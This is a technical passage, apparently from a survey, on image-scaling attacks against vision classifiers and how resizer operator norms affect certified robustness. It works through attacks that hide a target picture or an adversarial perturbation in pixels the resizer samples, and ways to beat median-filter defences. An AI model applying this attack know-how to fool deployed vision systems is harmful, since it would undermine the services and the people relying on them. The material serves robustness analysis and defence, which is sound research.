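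minimise ‖δ‖₂² subject to ‖A(x + δ) − y‖∞ ≤ τ and 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 255.

Here τ is the tolerance on each resized pixel, which Xiao and colleagues set to 1% of full brightness, about 2.5 grey levels. (They also define a weaker attack, in which the attacker doesn't care what the raw image looks like as long as it differs from the target.)

For a general resizer this is a quadratic program with one unknown per raw pixel, so a 1120 × 1120 image has 1,254,400 unknowns per colour channel. Xiao and colleagues make it manageable by undoing the two resizing passes in reverse order, one column or row at a time.

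The attacker needs no solver for nearest-neighbour resizing. Each resized pixel depends on exactly one raw pixel, and no two resized pixels share one, so the problem separates into 50,176 independent problems per channel. Suppose a sampled raw pixel has value 90 and the target value is 200. With τ = 0, the attacker sets the pixel to 200. With τ = 2.5, 198 is enough. The attacker leaves every unsampled pixel alone, since changing one would lengthen δ without affecting the output.

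With τ = 0 the length of the smallest raw change is therefore

‖δ‖₂ = ‖y − Ax‖₂,

the distance between the target and the honestly resized image. The attacker makes the same total change as someone who tampers with the resized tensor directly.

Fixed-width bilinear resizing reads up to four raw pixels for each resized one. Where all four have weight 1/4, the smallest change that reaches a target value adds the same amount to each. If their values are 100, 104, 96 and 100 and the target is 160, the attacker adds 60 to each, a change of length 120. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (Lohn, 2020) uses a simpler method, copying the target value into all four. This makes the change slightly longer, about 120.1, but never pushes a pixel past black or white.

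The attacker has to know A, which is easy to recover from any resizer that will accept an image. Xiao and colleagues feed it a square image that is white along the diagonal and black elsewhere, and shrink it along one axis only. The output is 255 times the one-axis matrix L, up to rounding, and they rescale each row so that its weights add up to 1. Whoever runs the system can use the same trick to compute ‖A‖ for a certificate. (An 8-bit image can't store negative values, so kernels with negative weights need a floating-point version.)

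### Odd and even scale factors

As in the eight-pixel example, nearest-neighbour resizing has norm 1 in ℓ2, ℓ∞ and ℓ1 for every β ≥ 1, so the certified radius carries over to the raw image unchanged in all three. The root-mean-square amplification equals β.

The norm of fixed-width bilinear resizing depends on where the kernel lands. When a library aligns pixel centres, it places the kernel for resized pixel p at position

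(p + 1/2)·β − 1/2

in the raw row, counting both from zero. Quiring and colleagues found this formula in OpenCV, and Lohn gives an equivalent one for bilinear resizing. At β = 5 the positions are 2, 7, 12 and so on. These are whole numbers, so the kernel sits exactly on a raw pixel and its neighbours get weight zero. At β = 4 the positions are 1.5, 5.5, 9.5 and so on, halfway between two pixels, which get 1/2 each. The first two rows of L are then

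```
β = 5    0   0   1   0   0   0   0   0   0   0
         0   0   0   0   0   0   0   1   0   0

β = 4    0  1/2 1/2  0   0   0   0   0
         0   0   0   0   0  1/2 1/2  0
```

For every odd β, the "bilinear" matrix is a nearest-neighbour matrix, so ‖A‖ = 1. For every even β, each row of L has squared length 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2 and no two rows overlap, so ‖L‖ = 1/√2 and ‖A‖ = ‖L‖² = 1/2. The ℓ∞ norm is 1 in both cases because no weight is negative.

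| β | Nearest-neighbour: pixels read | Nearest-neighbour: amplification | Bilinear: pixels read | Bilinear: ‖A‖ in ℓ2 | Bilinear: amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 2 | 100% | 1/2 | 1 |
| 3 | 11% | 3 | 11% | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 6.3% | 4 | 25% | 1/2 | 2 |
| 5 | 4% | 5 | 4% | 1 | 5 |
| 8 | 1.6% | 8 | 6.3% | 1/2 | 4 |
| 9 | 1.2% | 9 | 1.2% | 1 | 9 |

For a network that reads 224 × 224 pixels with a certified ℓ2 radius of 0.5, a raw image of 896 × 896 pixels (β = 4) has a raw radius of 1.0. Enlarging the raw image to 1120 × 1120 (β = 5) cuts the raw radius to 0.5, although the network, the certificate and the resizing call stay the same.

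If β is not a whole number, the kernel falls at a different offset for each resized pixel. Weights of 1 − s and s along one axis give a row of squared length (1 − s)² + s², which lies between 1/2 and 1. The norm depends on the largest of these, and in a long line of pixels at least one kernel usually lands very close to a raw pixel, where the squared length is close to 1. For example, shrinking 2000 pixels to 299 gives ‖A‖ ≈ 0.997. A norm of 1/2 therefore occurs only when β is even, and 1 is the sensible default for anyone who doesn't control the size of incoming images.

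Quiring and colleagues describe the odd case as a downgrade attack, because whoever supplies the image can choose its size so that OpenCV's bilinear resizer behaves like nearest-neighbour. The same happens to OpenCV's bicubic and Lanczos resizers, whose wider kernels also give zero weight to all neighbours when centred on a pixel. TensorFlow 1.x placed its kernels at p·β by default, so every whole-number β had this effect there. At β = 4, "bilinear" had norm 1 in TensorFlow 1.x and 1/2 in OpenCV. The original wolf image had scale factors of 3 and 1, both odd, so Caffe's OpenCV resizer copied every third column.

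Other libraries use these matrices too. *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (2021) notes that MXNet's resizer is a wrapper around OpenCV's and that Keras shares TensorFlow's. The matrices may be less common in newer systems, since none of the vision-language pipelines audited in *Certified Interface Aliases* (2026) used OpenCV or TensorFlow for resizing.

### How many decibels the attacker gains

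Papers on scaling attacks often measure how well a change hides by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which compares the attack image with the untouched original:

PSNR = 10·log₁₀(255² / mean squared change).

A higher value means a closer match. Quiring and colleagues treat anything above 25 decibels (dB) as a strong match and anything below 15 dB as a failed attack.

Suppose the attacker could tamper with the resized tensor directly and replace the honest picture Ax with y. That would give some baseline PSNR, which depends only on how different the two pictures are. When the attacker works through a nearest-neighbour resizer, the sum of squared changes is the same, but the raw image has β² times as many pixels. The mean squared change is therefore β² times smaller, and the PSNR rises by

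10·log₁₀(β²) = 20·log₁₀(β) decibels.

The gain is 6 dB at β = 2, 14 dB at β = 5 and 20 dB at β = 10.

Fixed-width bilinear resizing gives the same gain as nearest-neighbour at odd β. At even β the smallest change is twice as long, so the gain is 20·log₁₀(β/2), or 6 dB less. In both cases the gain is the root-mean-square amplification in decibels. For β that is not a whole number, averaging over all kernel offsets gives a gain about 3.9 dB below that of nearest-neighbour, if we ignore the limits on pixel values.

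Wang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *One-to-Multiple Clean-Label Image Camouflage (OmClic) based Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning*, provide data to check the formula. They hid a 64 × 64 picture in raw images of 448 × 448 pixels (β = 7) and 1024 × 1024 pixels (β = 16). The formula predicts that the PSNR rises by 20·log₁₀(16/7) = 7.2 dB between the two sizes. The measured rises were 7.0 dB for faces, 6.9 dB for animals and 7.1 dB for landscapes. With the older method of Xiao and colleagues, the rises varied more, from 5.9 to 8.4 dB, and averaged 7.5 dB. Wang and colleagues use nearest-neighbour resizing in their first demonstration but do not name the resizer for this comparison. It was probably also nearest-neighbour. Because β = 7 is odd and β = 16 is even, fixed-width bilinear with aligned centres would have gained only about 1.2 dB.

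They also hid two or three copies of the same picture at different sizes in one raw image, so that the attack would work on networks with different input sizes. If each overwritten pixel changes by about the same amount on average, the PSNR should fall by ten times the logarithm of the factor by which the number of overwritten pixels grows. The results for the 1024 × 1024 images are close to this prediction.

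| Hidden copies | Raw pixels overwritten | PSNR, faces | PSNR, animals | PSNR, landscapes | Predicted fall | Measured fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 0.4% | 34.4 | 32.1 | 33.6 | – | – |
| 64 and 96 | 1.3% | 29.3 | 27.0 | 28.4 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| 64, 96 and 114 | 2.5% | 26.4 | 24.1 | 25.5 | 8.1 | 8.0 |

To predict an absolute PSNR, we also need the baseline. Quiring and colleagues' attack on area resizing, where skipped pixels give the attacker no help, averaged 8.6 dB for random pairs of ImageNet photographs, which corresponds to a root-mean-square difference of about 95 grey levels. Adding the predicted gain of 14 dB gives 22.6 dB for nearest-neighbour at β = 5, and the PSNR reaches 25 dB at β ≈ 6.6. Subtracting the predicted gain from Wang and colleagues' single-copy figures leaves baselines between 8.0 and 10.6 dB, consistent with the 8.6 dB from area resizing.

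### Tests on networks and people

Quiring and colleagues ran the attack on 600 ImageNet photographs, each paired at random with a target from a different class. They chose 120 photographs for each of five ranges of β: 2–3, 3–4, 4–5, 5–7.5 and 7.5–10. When the horizontal and vertical scale factors differed, they used the smaller one. The network was VGG19.

They scored two objectives separately. The first was met if the network's top five classes for the shrunken attack image included at least one of its top five for the target. The attack met this objective with the nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic resizers in both OpenCV and TensorFlow.

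For the second objective, 36 people looked at three attack images from each range of β. For each image, they could choose one or more of three classes: the original photograph's, the hidden target's and an unrelated one. An attack succeeded only if the participant chose the original class alone. Against OpenCV and TensorFlow, attacks began to succeed once β was large enough, and when β was above 5, participants missed most of the hidden images. The PSNR also rose with β, exceeding 25 dB at large values.

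The 15 dB limit is lenient. By the formula, nearest-neighbour attacks pass it at β ≈ 2.1, where the attacker still overwrites more than a fifth of the raw pixels. The human results are a better guide to what people notice, although the participants' task was to name what a picture showed. Someone who suspects tampering can zoom in, and Lohn points out that the altered pixels are then visible as a regular grid.

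A computer can also detect the grid. Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023), in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, search the image's frequency spectrum for peaks at the spacing the resizer's sampling grid would produce. When the attack replaced the whole picture, the better of their two frequency tests correctly classified every attacked and clean test image. An attacker who knew about the tests could evade them, but methods that compare the sampled pixels with their neighbours held up better.

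Lohn tested a larger scale factor, β ≈ 6.7, at which the four pixels used for each target value make up about 9% of the raw image. He resized 1,000 ImageNet photographs to 2000 × 2000 pixels and hid another photograph in each, designed to appear when TensorFlow's default resizer shrank the image to the 299 × 299 input of the Inception V3 network. Inception classified the attack images with the visible photograph's label 0.2% of the time and with the hidden one's 86.6% of the time, close to its 86.9% accuracy on clean photographs.

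The attack depends on the exact matrix A. Lohn gave the same images to VGG16, which takes 224 × 224 inputs and so samples a different grid. VGG16 never ranked the hidden photograph's class first. Its accuracy on the visible photographs still fell from 71.3% to 34.3%, because some of the altered pixels fell on its grid and acted as noise. With antialiasing, Inception again recognised the visible photograph in 82.1% of cases.

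### Why the certificate still holds

These results are consistent with the network's certificate, even though the attacker changes the label by altering 4% of the raw pixels and a person notices nothing. A certificate of radius ε covers a raw change δ only if ‖Aδ‖ ≤ ε, and in a scaling attack ‖Aδ‖ is far larger than ε.

Suppose β = 5, the resized colour tensor is 224 × 224 pixels, and two unrelated photographs differ by 95 grey levels root-mean-square. On the 0-to-1 scale, the attack moves the resized tensor by (95/255)·√150,528, or about 144 in ℓ2 norm, which is nearly 300 times a certified radius of 0.5. Because nearest-neighbour resizing has norm 1 and the attack changes only sampled pixels, the raw change also has length 144 and exceeds the raw radius by the same factor.

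No useful classifier could have a certificate that covers this attack, because the attack changes the resized tensor from an ordinary picture of a sheep to an ordinary picture of a wolf. A certificate large enough to include both would require the network to give them the same label. Scaling attacks therefore work even on a network that is robust to adversarial examples, as Quiring and colleagues say. The network may even have a valid certificate for the wolf image, proving that small changes to the resized tensor would not change the label "wolf".

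A small average change to the raw image can be a large change for the network. Over the whole raw image, the attack's root-mean-square change is 19 grey levels, which is a PSNR of 22.6 dB. The resized tensor contains only the altered pixels, so its root-mean-square change is 95 grey levels. The root-mean-square amplification is the ratio of the two, which is 5.

The attack never looks small in ℓ∞. Some sampled pixels may go from nearly black to nearly white, and the largest change to a single pixel is the same before and after resizing. Counting altered pixels is even more misleading than averaging, because the altered pixels make up 4% of the raw image but 100% of the resized one.

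An attacker who only wants to change the label also doesn't need to replace the whole picture. The certificate ends at a distance of 0.5, and replacing the sheep with a wolf is a change of 144. Many changes between those two distances leave the resized picture looking like a sheep but may still mislead the network.

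## Adversarial examples optimised through the resizer

A scaling attack that swaps in an unrelated photograph moves the resized tensor by an ℓ2 distance of about 144, which is hundreds of times a certified radius of 0.5. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz, 2021) describes an attack whose raw images still show the original picture after downscaling, plus a faint adversarial perturbation. On the resized tensor, this perturbation typically has an ℓ2 norm between 1 and 5. That is only 2 to 10 times the certified radius, so this attack comes closest to what a certificate covers.

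### Design of the experiment

Gao and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and 1,000 faces from CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. The raw images measured 672 × 672 pixels and the networks took 224 × 224 inputs, so β = 3. The ImageNet network classified the object in the photograph, and the CelebA network predicted whether the person's mouth was slightly open. They shrank the images with OpenCV's bilinear resizer, which at β = 3 copies every third pixel along each axis.

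The attacker could submit images and see the resulting labels, but not the network's weights or confidence. One attack that works under these conditions, HopSkipJump, starts from a picture that the network already gets wrong and moves it towards the original until the label is about to flip back. It then tries many small random perturbations, works out from the labels which way the boundary between the two classes faces, takes a step and repeats. The other attack, Sign-OPT, searches for the direction in which the label changes at the shortest distance from the original.

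To compare images of different sizes, Gao and colleagues report the scaled ℓ2 norm, which is the raw norm divided by the scale factor:

scaled norm = ‖δ‖₂/β.

Dividing the norm by β makes changes to the raw and resized images comparable per pixel. For a network that reads 224 × 224 colour pixels, a scaled norm of 1 means a root-mean-square change of 0.66 grey levels, whatever the size of the raw image. When the attacker works on the network alone, β = 1 and the scaled norm equals the ordinary norm.

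### Why the search belongs in the resized space

Any part of a raw change that lies in the null space of A adds length without affecting the label. An attacker who runs HopSkipJump on the raw image without accounting for the resizer accumulates a lot of this useless change. At β = 3, the resizer reads one pixel in nine. Random noise on the other eight cannot affect the label, but it doesn't average out completely, so each step adds some of it to the image. If read and unread pixels end up changed by similar amounts, the total squared length is nine times that of the useful part, so the change is three times as long as it needs to be. By the same reasoning, for a general scale factor β it is β times as long as it needs to be.

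Gao and colleagues avoid this by drawing the random noise u in the resized space and mapping it back to the raw image. An exact mapping would give A⁺u, the smallest raw change that produces u. They instead use the gradient of ‖A(x + δ) − (Ax + u)‖² at δ = 0, which takes less computation and equals Aᵀu up to a constant factor. When all the singular values of A are equal, as they are at β = 3, Aᵀu and A⁺u point in the same direction, so the gradient should work equally well. On 50 faces, solving for the exact mapping numerically gave a scaled norm of 1.68, and using the gradient gave 1.72.

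Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, leave the resizer out of the search. Most systems accept images of any size, so the attacker can submit 224 × 224 images, which the resizer passes on unchanged. The attacker finds an adversarial example at that size and then uses the pseudo-inverse to transfer the change to the large image. This requires knowing which resizer the system uses. Sitawarin and colleagues identified it in about 49 queries when it was one of the common types, using only the labels the system returned.

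Gao and colleagues also tried a two-step method, which attacks the network first and then hides the perturbation with a scaling attack. It did worse with 20,000 queries than searching through the resizer did with 5,000, probably because the scaling attack is less precise. That attack lets every resized pixel miss its target by a small tolerance, one grey level or more in earlier work, while the pseudo-inverse leaves no such error. A perturbation of norm 1.78 averages only 1.2 grey levels per value, so an error of one grey level or more can push the image back across the boundary.

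### The conversion rule on CelebA

When β is odd, the resizer copies pixels and has an ℓ2 norm of 1. The raw norm of the smallest adversarial change should therefore not depend on β, and the scaled norm should be the norm found for the network alone divided by β. Gao and colleagues ran HopSkipJump on CelebA at β = 3 and at β = 5, with raw images of 1120 × 1120 pixels.

| Queries | Network alone | β = 3, predicted | β = 3, measured | β = 5, predicted | β = 5, measured |
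|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5.26 | 1.75 | 1.73 | 1.05 | 1.03 |
| 15,000 | 4.16 | 1.39 | 1.37 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| 20,000 | 3.58 | 1.19 | 1.17 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

All six measurements fall within about 2% of the prediction. The root-mean-square change at 10,000 queries drops from 3.5 grey levels on the network alone to 1.1 at β = 3 and 0.7 at β = 5, because the attacker spreads the same total change over a larger image.

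The share of successful attacks rises with β. With 10,000 queries and a limit of 2.0 on the scaled norm, the attacker succeeded on 10.8% of faces against the network alone, 59.6% at β = 3 and 90.4% at β = 5. The same limit allows a change of 2 on the resized tensor for the network alone and 10 at β = 5.

### The larger fall on ImageNet

The ImageNet results at β = 3 follow the rule less closely. The last column gives the result when the attacker draws noise over all raw pixels.

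| Attack | Queries | Network alone | Predicted | Noise drawn in resized space | Noise drawn over all raw pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 10,000 | 1.78 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 1.42 |
| HopSkipJump | 15,000 | 1.19 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 1.01 |
| HopSkipJump | 20,000 | 0.94 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| Sign-OPT | 10,000 | 1.79 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 1.58 |
| Sign-OPT | 15,000 | 1.22 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 1.10 |
| Sign-OPT | 20,000 | 0.99 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.90 |

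With HopSkipJump at 10,000 queries, the norm falls from 1.78 to 0.45, a factor of 4.0 rather than the 3 the rule predicts. A perfect search would give exactly 3 on every image, so HopSkipJump must have stopped further from the best solution on the network alone than through the resizer. In the table, its factor shrinks to 3.4 with more queries and Sign-OPT's stays close to 3 throughout, which fits this explanation.

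It is less clear why HopSkipJump did relatively worse on the network alone. The attack's settings may be part of the reason, since Gao and colleagues kept the defaults, and Sitawarin and colleagues found that tuning usually shortens the adversarial change by a factor of about 1.5. But HopSkipJump followed the rule almost exactly on CelebA, so the settings can't be the whole explanation.

The attack also worked on Tencent's commercial image-recognition service. On 100 ImageNet photographs, with 3,000 queries per photograph (costing $1.18), searching through the resizer cut the median scaled norm from 7.42 to 1.92, a factor of 3.9. The factor was 2.5 at 1,000 queries and 2.3 at 2,000, so these figures are too noisy to test the rule.

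### A second test in raw units

Sitawarin and colleagues used a different ImageNet network and measured the raw ℓ2 norm without dividing by β. Attacking the network alone, HopSkipJump needed an average change of 3.6. With nearest-neighbour resizing, the rule predicts that an attacker who searches in the resized space will still need 3.6 at every raw size. An attacker who ignores the resizer is predicted to need 3.6β, because it also changes pixels that the resizer discards.

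| Raw side | β | Ignoring the resizer, predicted | Ignoring the resizer, measured | Searching in resized space, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1.14 | 4.1 | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| 512 | 2.29 | 8.2 | 8.1 | 3.6 |
| 1024 | 4.57 | 16.5 | 16.5 | 3.7 |

With another attack, QEBA, the change stayed about 4.5 to 4.8 times too long at every budget from 500 to 50,000 queries.

Sitawarin and colleagues stress that resizing weakens standard attacks, while Gao and colleagues stress that it strengthens theirs. Most of this apparent disagreement comes from the choice of norm and baseline. Compared with attacking the network alone, an attacker who ignores the resizer does β times worse in raw units and equally well in scaled units. An attacker who accounts for the resizer does equally well in raw units and β times better in scaled units.

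Fixed-width bilinear resizing at these sizes is a harder test because the singular values are no longer equal. If the library aligns pixel centres, shrinking either 512 or 1024 pixels to 224 puts the kernel at seven different offsets, and ‖A‖ is 0.87, so a resized change of 3.6 needs a raw change of at least 3.6/0.87 = 4.1. If the resized change is spread evenly over all the offsets, the smallest raw change is about 1.57 times as long, or 5.7. Sitawarin and colleagues measured 5.9 from 512 pixels and 6.0 from 1024. When they instead searched on the raw image and favoured directions that the resizer weakens least, they got slightly lower values of 5.5 and 5.6. Some resized pixels take a larger raw change to move than others, so the shortest resized change is not always the one that needs the shortest raw change.

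### The ℓ∞ norm

Gao and colleagues expect no gain for an attacker who limits the largest change to any one pixel. The conversion rule gives the same result, because nearest-neighbour and fixed-width bilinear resizing both have an ℓ∞ norm of 1 at every β. If an attacker must change some resized pixel by 4 grey levels, some raw pixel must also change by at least 4. The gain in scaled ℓ2 comes from averaging the change over unread pixels, and a maximum involves no averaging. An attacker who ignores the resizer therefore doesn't make a larger ℓ∞ change than necessary, since changing the unread pixels by up to 4 grey levels leaves the maximum at 4. Such an attacker can still waste queries on those pixels.

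### What a certificate would add

None of these networks had a certificate. Each measured norm is the size of a change that altered the label, and the search may have missed smaller ones.

Suppose the CelebA network had a certified ℓ2 radius of 0.5 at some face. At β = 3 or β = 5, no raw change with an ℓ2 norm below 0.5 could alter the label. In scaled units this limit is ε/(β‖A‖), the certified radius divided by the root-mean-square amplification. It falls from 0.5 for the network alone to 0.17 at β = 3 and 0.10 at β = 5. An attack with a scaled norm of 0.2 at β = 5 has a raw norm of 1.0, so it would be consistent with the certificate.

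Anyone who tests a certified system by attacking it should search in the resized space too. In the experiment with 1024 × 1024 images, a tester who ignored the resizer would have reported that the system withstands average changes of up to 16.5, although changes of 3.7 were enough to defeat it.

### The median filter

Quiring and colleagues designed two filters to stop scaling attacks. Both run before the resizer and replace only the pixels that it will read. One filter replaces each of these pixels with the median of the raw pixels in a 2β × 2β window around it, and the other uses a randomly chosen pixel from the same window. Both exclude the window's other pixels that the resizer will read.

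None of the original scaling attacks produced its target class after either filter was applied. The median filter restored the network's original prediction for at least 99.6% of attack images and preserved it for at least 98.9% of untouched ones. The random filter is faster but adds noise, and its corresponding figures ranged from 88% to 98% depending on the resizer. Quiring and colleagues then let the attacker adapt to the median filter. The adapted attack began to succeed only when it could alter about 40% of the pixels in each window, and altering 20% already left clear traces.

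Small perturbations are a different matter. Consider a window with nine usable pixels:

92, 95, 97, 99, **100**, 101, 104, 108, 115.

To hide a pixel of value 160, the attacker has to raise five of the window's pixels to 160, a change of length 122. Raising the median from 100 to 101 only requires changing the middle pixel by one grey level. As long as the order of the values stays the same, the median is a copy of one pixel, so a small change to that pixel passes through in full. Because the windows overlap, the same pixel may be the median of several windows, and the change to the resized tensor is then larger than the change to the raw image. A guarantee that has to hold for every image is therefore no better with the median filter than with plain sampling.

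In practice the filter still makes the attack harder. On ImageNet at β = 3 and 10,000 queries, Gao and colleagues needed a scaled norm of 1.24 with the median filter, compared with 0.45 without it and 1.78 on the network alone. They also had to change the search, because if HopSkipJump keeps raising one pixel, the median stops changing once that pixel passes its neighbour, and further steps give the attack no information. They therefore estimated the boundary's direction with a weighted average in place of the median. Without this change the norm was 6.01, so testing only the unmodified attack would have greatly overstated the filter's strength.

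Three detectors that other researchers had built to spot scaling attacks also failed. One shrinks and re-enlarges the image, one applies a minimum filter, and one looks for peaks in the frequency spectrum. The perturbations were too small to leave the traces these detectors look for.

### The random filter

The random filter was the only one of the five defences that Gao and colleagues could not beat. Each filtered pixel equals the mean of its window when averaged over the random choices, and they show that any resizer applied afterwards therefore behaves on average like uniform averaging. Full access to the network's weights did not help the attacker either.

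The size of the resized change supports the same conclusion. A window holds 4β² pixels, and each raw pixel lies in about four windows, so when the resizer is nearest-neighbour, each raw pixel is copied into the resized tensor about 4/(4β²) = 1/β² times on average. The expected squared length of the resized change is therefore about ‖δ‖²/β², wherever the attacker puts the change. At β = 5, a raw change of norm 2.5 typically moves the resized tensor by about 0.5, whereas with plain nearest-neighbour resizing an attacker could move it by 2.5.

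This is an average, but a certificate needs a bound that always holds. In any single run the filter copies particular pixels, which could by chance be the ones the attacker changed. Averaging the pixels directly gives the same reduction in every run, without the random noise that lowers the filter's accuracy somewhat.

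## Resizing that averages every pixel

When a resizer averages separate blocks of β × β raw pixels, a certified ℓ2 radius becomes β times larger on the raw image, the largest increase possible with any resizer. This method is called "area" in OpenCV and TensorFlow and "box" in Pillow.

### Averaging in blocks

Each row of A has β² entries equal to 1/β² and zeros elsewhere. If β is a whole number, no two rows use the same raw pixel, and the three norms follow directly.

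- In ℓ2, each diagonal entry of AAᵀ is β² · (1/β²)² = 1/β² and the other entries are zero. Every singular value is therefore 1/β, and so is ‖A‖.
- In ℓ∞, the entries of each row add up to 1, so ‖A‖ = 1.
- In ℓ1, each column has a single non-zero entry, 1/β², so ‖A‖ = 1/β².

A certified radius ε on the resized image therefore becomes βε in ℓ2, stays at ε in ℓ∞ and becomes β²ε in ℓ1 on the raw image. For β = 2, this gives the doubled ℓ2 radius that Cohen and colleagues prove for smoothed classifiers. Rounding the resized output to whole grey levels can undo the gain. With ε = 0.5 and β = 5, the raw ℓ2 radius is 2.5. An attacker reaches it by raising all 25 pixels of one block by 0.5, a change of length 0.5 · √25 = 2.5, which moves one resized pixel by 0.5. The root-mean-square amplification β‖A‖ is exactly 1, so the guarantee per pixel is the same on the raw image as on the resized tensor.

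If β is not a whole number, the result depends on how the resizer treats raw pixels that straddle two blocks. A resizer that shrinks five pixels to two can split the middle pixel, using weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 for the first block and the same weights in reverse for the second. Each raw pixel then has a total weight of 0.4 = 1/β, and the norm stays at 1/β. But according to Pillow's *Concepts* page, the box filter assigns each raw pixel to one resized pixel, with identical weights. Five pixels then form a block of three and a block of two. The smaller block has weights of 1/2, so ‖A‖ is 1/2 for a square image instead of 0.4. In general, the norm is 1/⌊β⌋, where ⌊β⌋ is β rounded down. Shrinking 1024 pixels to 224 (β ≈ 4.57) therefore gives a raw radius of 4ε. For β between 1 and 2, some blocks contain a single pixel, so the box filter does no better than nearest-neighbour.

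### Antialiased bilinear resizing

The antialiased bilinear kernel is a triangle 2β pixels wide. At β = 5, two neighbouring rows of the one-axis matrix L look like this, with every entry divided by 25:

```
1  2  3  4  5  4  3  2  1  0  0  0  0  0
0  0  0  0  0  1  2  3  4  5  4  3  2  1
```

The rows overlap, so AAᵀ is no longer diagonal, but the inequality ‖A‖₂ ≤ √(‖A‖₁·‖A‖∞) still gives the norm. Higham (2021) proves it in *What Is a Matrix Norm?*. The square of ‖A‖₂ is the largest eigenvalue of AᵀA, and no eigenvalue exceeds the matrix's ℓ∞ norm, so ‖A‖₂² ≤ ‖AᵀA‖∞. The ℓ∞ norm of a product is at most the product of the ℓ∞ norms, so ‖AᵀA‖∞ ≤ ‖Aᵀ‖∞·‖A‖∞. The rows of Aᵀ are the columns of A, so ‖Aᵀ‖∞ = ‖A‖₁.

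Because the weights are non-negative and each row adds up to 1, ‖A‖∞ = 1. The inequality also involves the column sums, each of which is the total weight of one raw pixel across all the resized pixels. In the two rows above, a raw pixel one step to the right of the first centre has weight 4/25 in the first row and 1/25 in the second, which add up to 1/5. Every other interior pixel has the same total. Over both axes the total is 1/β², so the inequality gives ‖A‖₂ ≤ 1/β. Uniform brightening gives ‖A‖₂ ≥ 1/β, so apart from the borders the norm is 1/β, the same as for block averaging.

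Quiring and colleagues describe an ideal resizer that gives equal weight to every pixel under the kernel. For the ℓ2 norm, only the total weights must be equal, and the triangle kernel meets this condition even though its individual weights are unequal.

At the edge of the image, part of the kernel extends past the border. According to TensorFlow's documentation, only pixels inside the image then enter the sum, so the remaining weights must be scaled up to sum to 1. At β = 5 the first row becomes 3, 4, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, divided by 22. One raw pixel now has a total weight of 5/22 ≈ 0.227 per axis, and the inequality guarantees a raw radius of only 4.4ε. Calculating the largest eigenvalue of LLᵀ for 1120 pixels down to 224 gives ‖A‖ = 0.2007, so the true radius is 4.98ε. The border has a larger effect in ℓ1, where the worst case is a single raw pixel near a corner and the radius drops from 25ε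 to 19.4ε. It doesn't change the radius in ℓ∞.

These norms hold only if the software widens the kernel. According to Pillow's release notes, its bilinear filter read a fixed 2 × 2 pixels for each output pixel before version 2.7.0. The current version still does so for operations other than resizing, so a program that shrinks images with Pillow's general transform function gets the fixed kernel and its larger norm.

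### Worst-case and typical changes

The operator norm is the largest possible ratio between the size of a change after resizing and its size in the raw image. For most changes, the ratio is far smaller. Block averaging keeps only the average change in each block, and the rest lies in the null space, so it doesn't affect the downscaled image.

Averaging therefore preserves a change that is constant over each block, but removes most of the energy of independent random noise on each raw pixel. The average of β² independent values with standard deviation s has standard deviation s/β, so the mean squared noise per pixel falls to 1/β² of its raw value. At β = 5, noise typically needs an ℓ2 length of about 12.5 to move the resized tensor by 0.5, whereas a block-constant change needs only 2.5.

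| β = 5 | Nearest-neighbour | Block average | Antialiased bilinear |
|---|---|---|---|
| ‖A‖ in ℓ2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2007 |
| Raw radius for ε = 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.49 |
| Share of random noise energy per pixel that survives | 100% | 4% | 1.8% |
| Raw length needed per unit of resized change | 1 | 5 | 5 to 13.9 |

Quiring and colleagues expect a resizer to be more robust when its kernels overlap. The last row shows that overlap between bilinear kernels leaves the ℓ2 worst case unchanged, but an attacker needs a larger raw change to produce fine detail. A checkerboard of ±10 grey levels in the resized tensor requires a root-mean-square raw change of 10 grey levels with block averaging and about 28 with the bilinear kernel.

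Guo and colleagues study the same contrast with a photographer in the attacker's role. The photographer may change each pixel by at most 4 grey levels to spoil later AI edits, but the editor first shrinks the photograph by a factor the photographer doesn't know. For a 12-megapixel picture, this factor is between 1.7 and 7.1. Because a non-negative kernel cannot increase the ℓ∞ size of a change, no perturbation of the full photograph can do more damage than the best 4-grey-level perturbation of the shrunken one. A photographer who knew the factor could reach this limit by repeating each value of that perturbation across its block.

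A perturbation computed at full size is much less effective after shrinking. The usual optimiser moves each pixel up or down by a fixed step, and the result resembles random noise. Guo and colleagues prove that an ideal antialiased resizer that shrinks the image by a factor of β keeps only 1/β² of the energy of such a perturbation. They also measured how much the perturbation altered the editor's output, using LPIPS, a score of visible difference that is 0 for identical pictures. On 2-megapixel photographs the score was 0.157 without shrinking, 0.077 at a factor of 2 and 0.044 at a factor of 3. If the score were proportional to the perturbation's amplitude, which falls as 1/β, the last two scores would be 0.079 and 0.052. LPIPS need not be proportional to amplitude, and the editor is more sensitive to coarse patterns than to fine ones, so the agreement is about as close as one could expect.

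With the same limit of 4 grey levels, the paper's own method, SRIM, optimises the perturbation for whichever downscaling factor it currently survives worst. On larger photographs it scored between 0.46 and 0.52 at every factor tested from 2 to 8. This test used a Lanczos filter, which has some negative weights, but a box filter gave almost the same worst-case score in a smaller test (0.397 against 0.398). A certificate has to allow for an attacker who optimises the perturbation to survive downscaling.

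Most published protections were not designed to survive resizing. In *Do Protective Perturbations Really Protect Portrait Privacy under Real-world Image Transformations?*, Sun, Lan and colleagues (2026) applied several protections to 100 celebrity portraits, compressed the results as JPEGs and halved their width and height. They then compared AI edits of these portraits with edits of the unprotected originals. For DF-RAP, the match rose from 12.9 to 27.4 decibels, so the protection had largely stopped working, while for FaceLock it rose only from 16.6 to 17.3. Compression contributed to both figures, but the researchers judge that shrinking alone defeats most of the protections.

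### Attacks on area resizing

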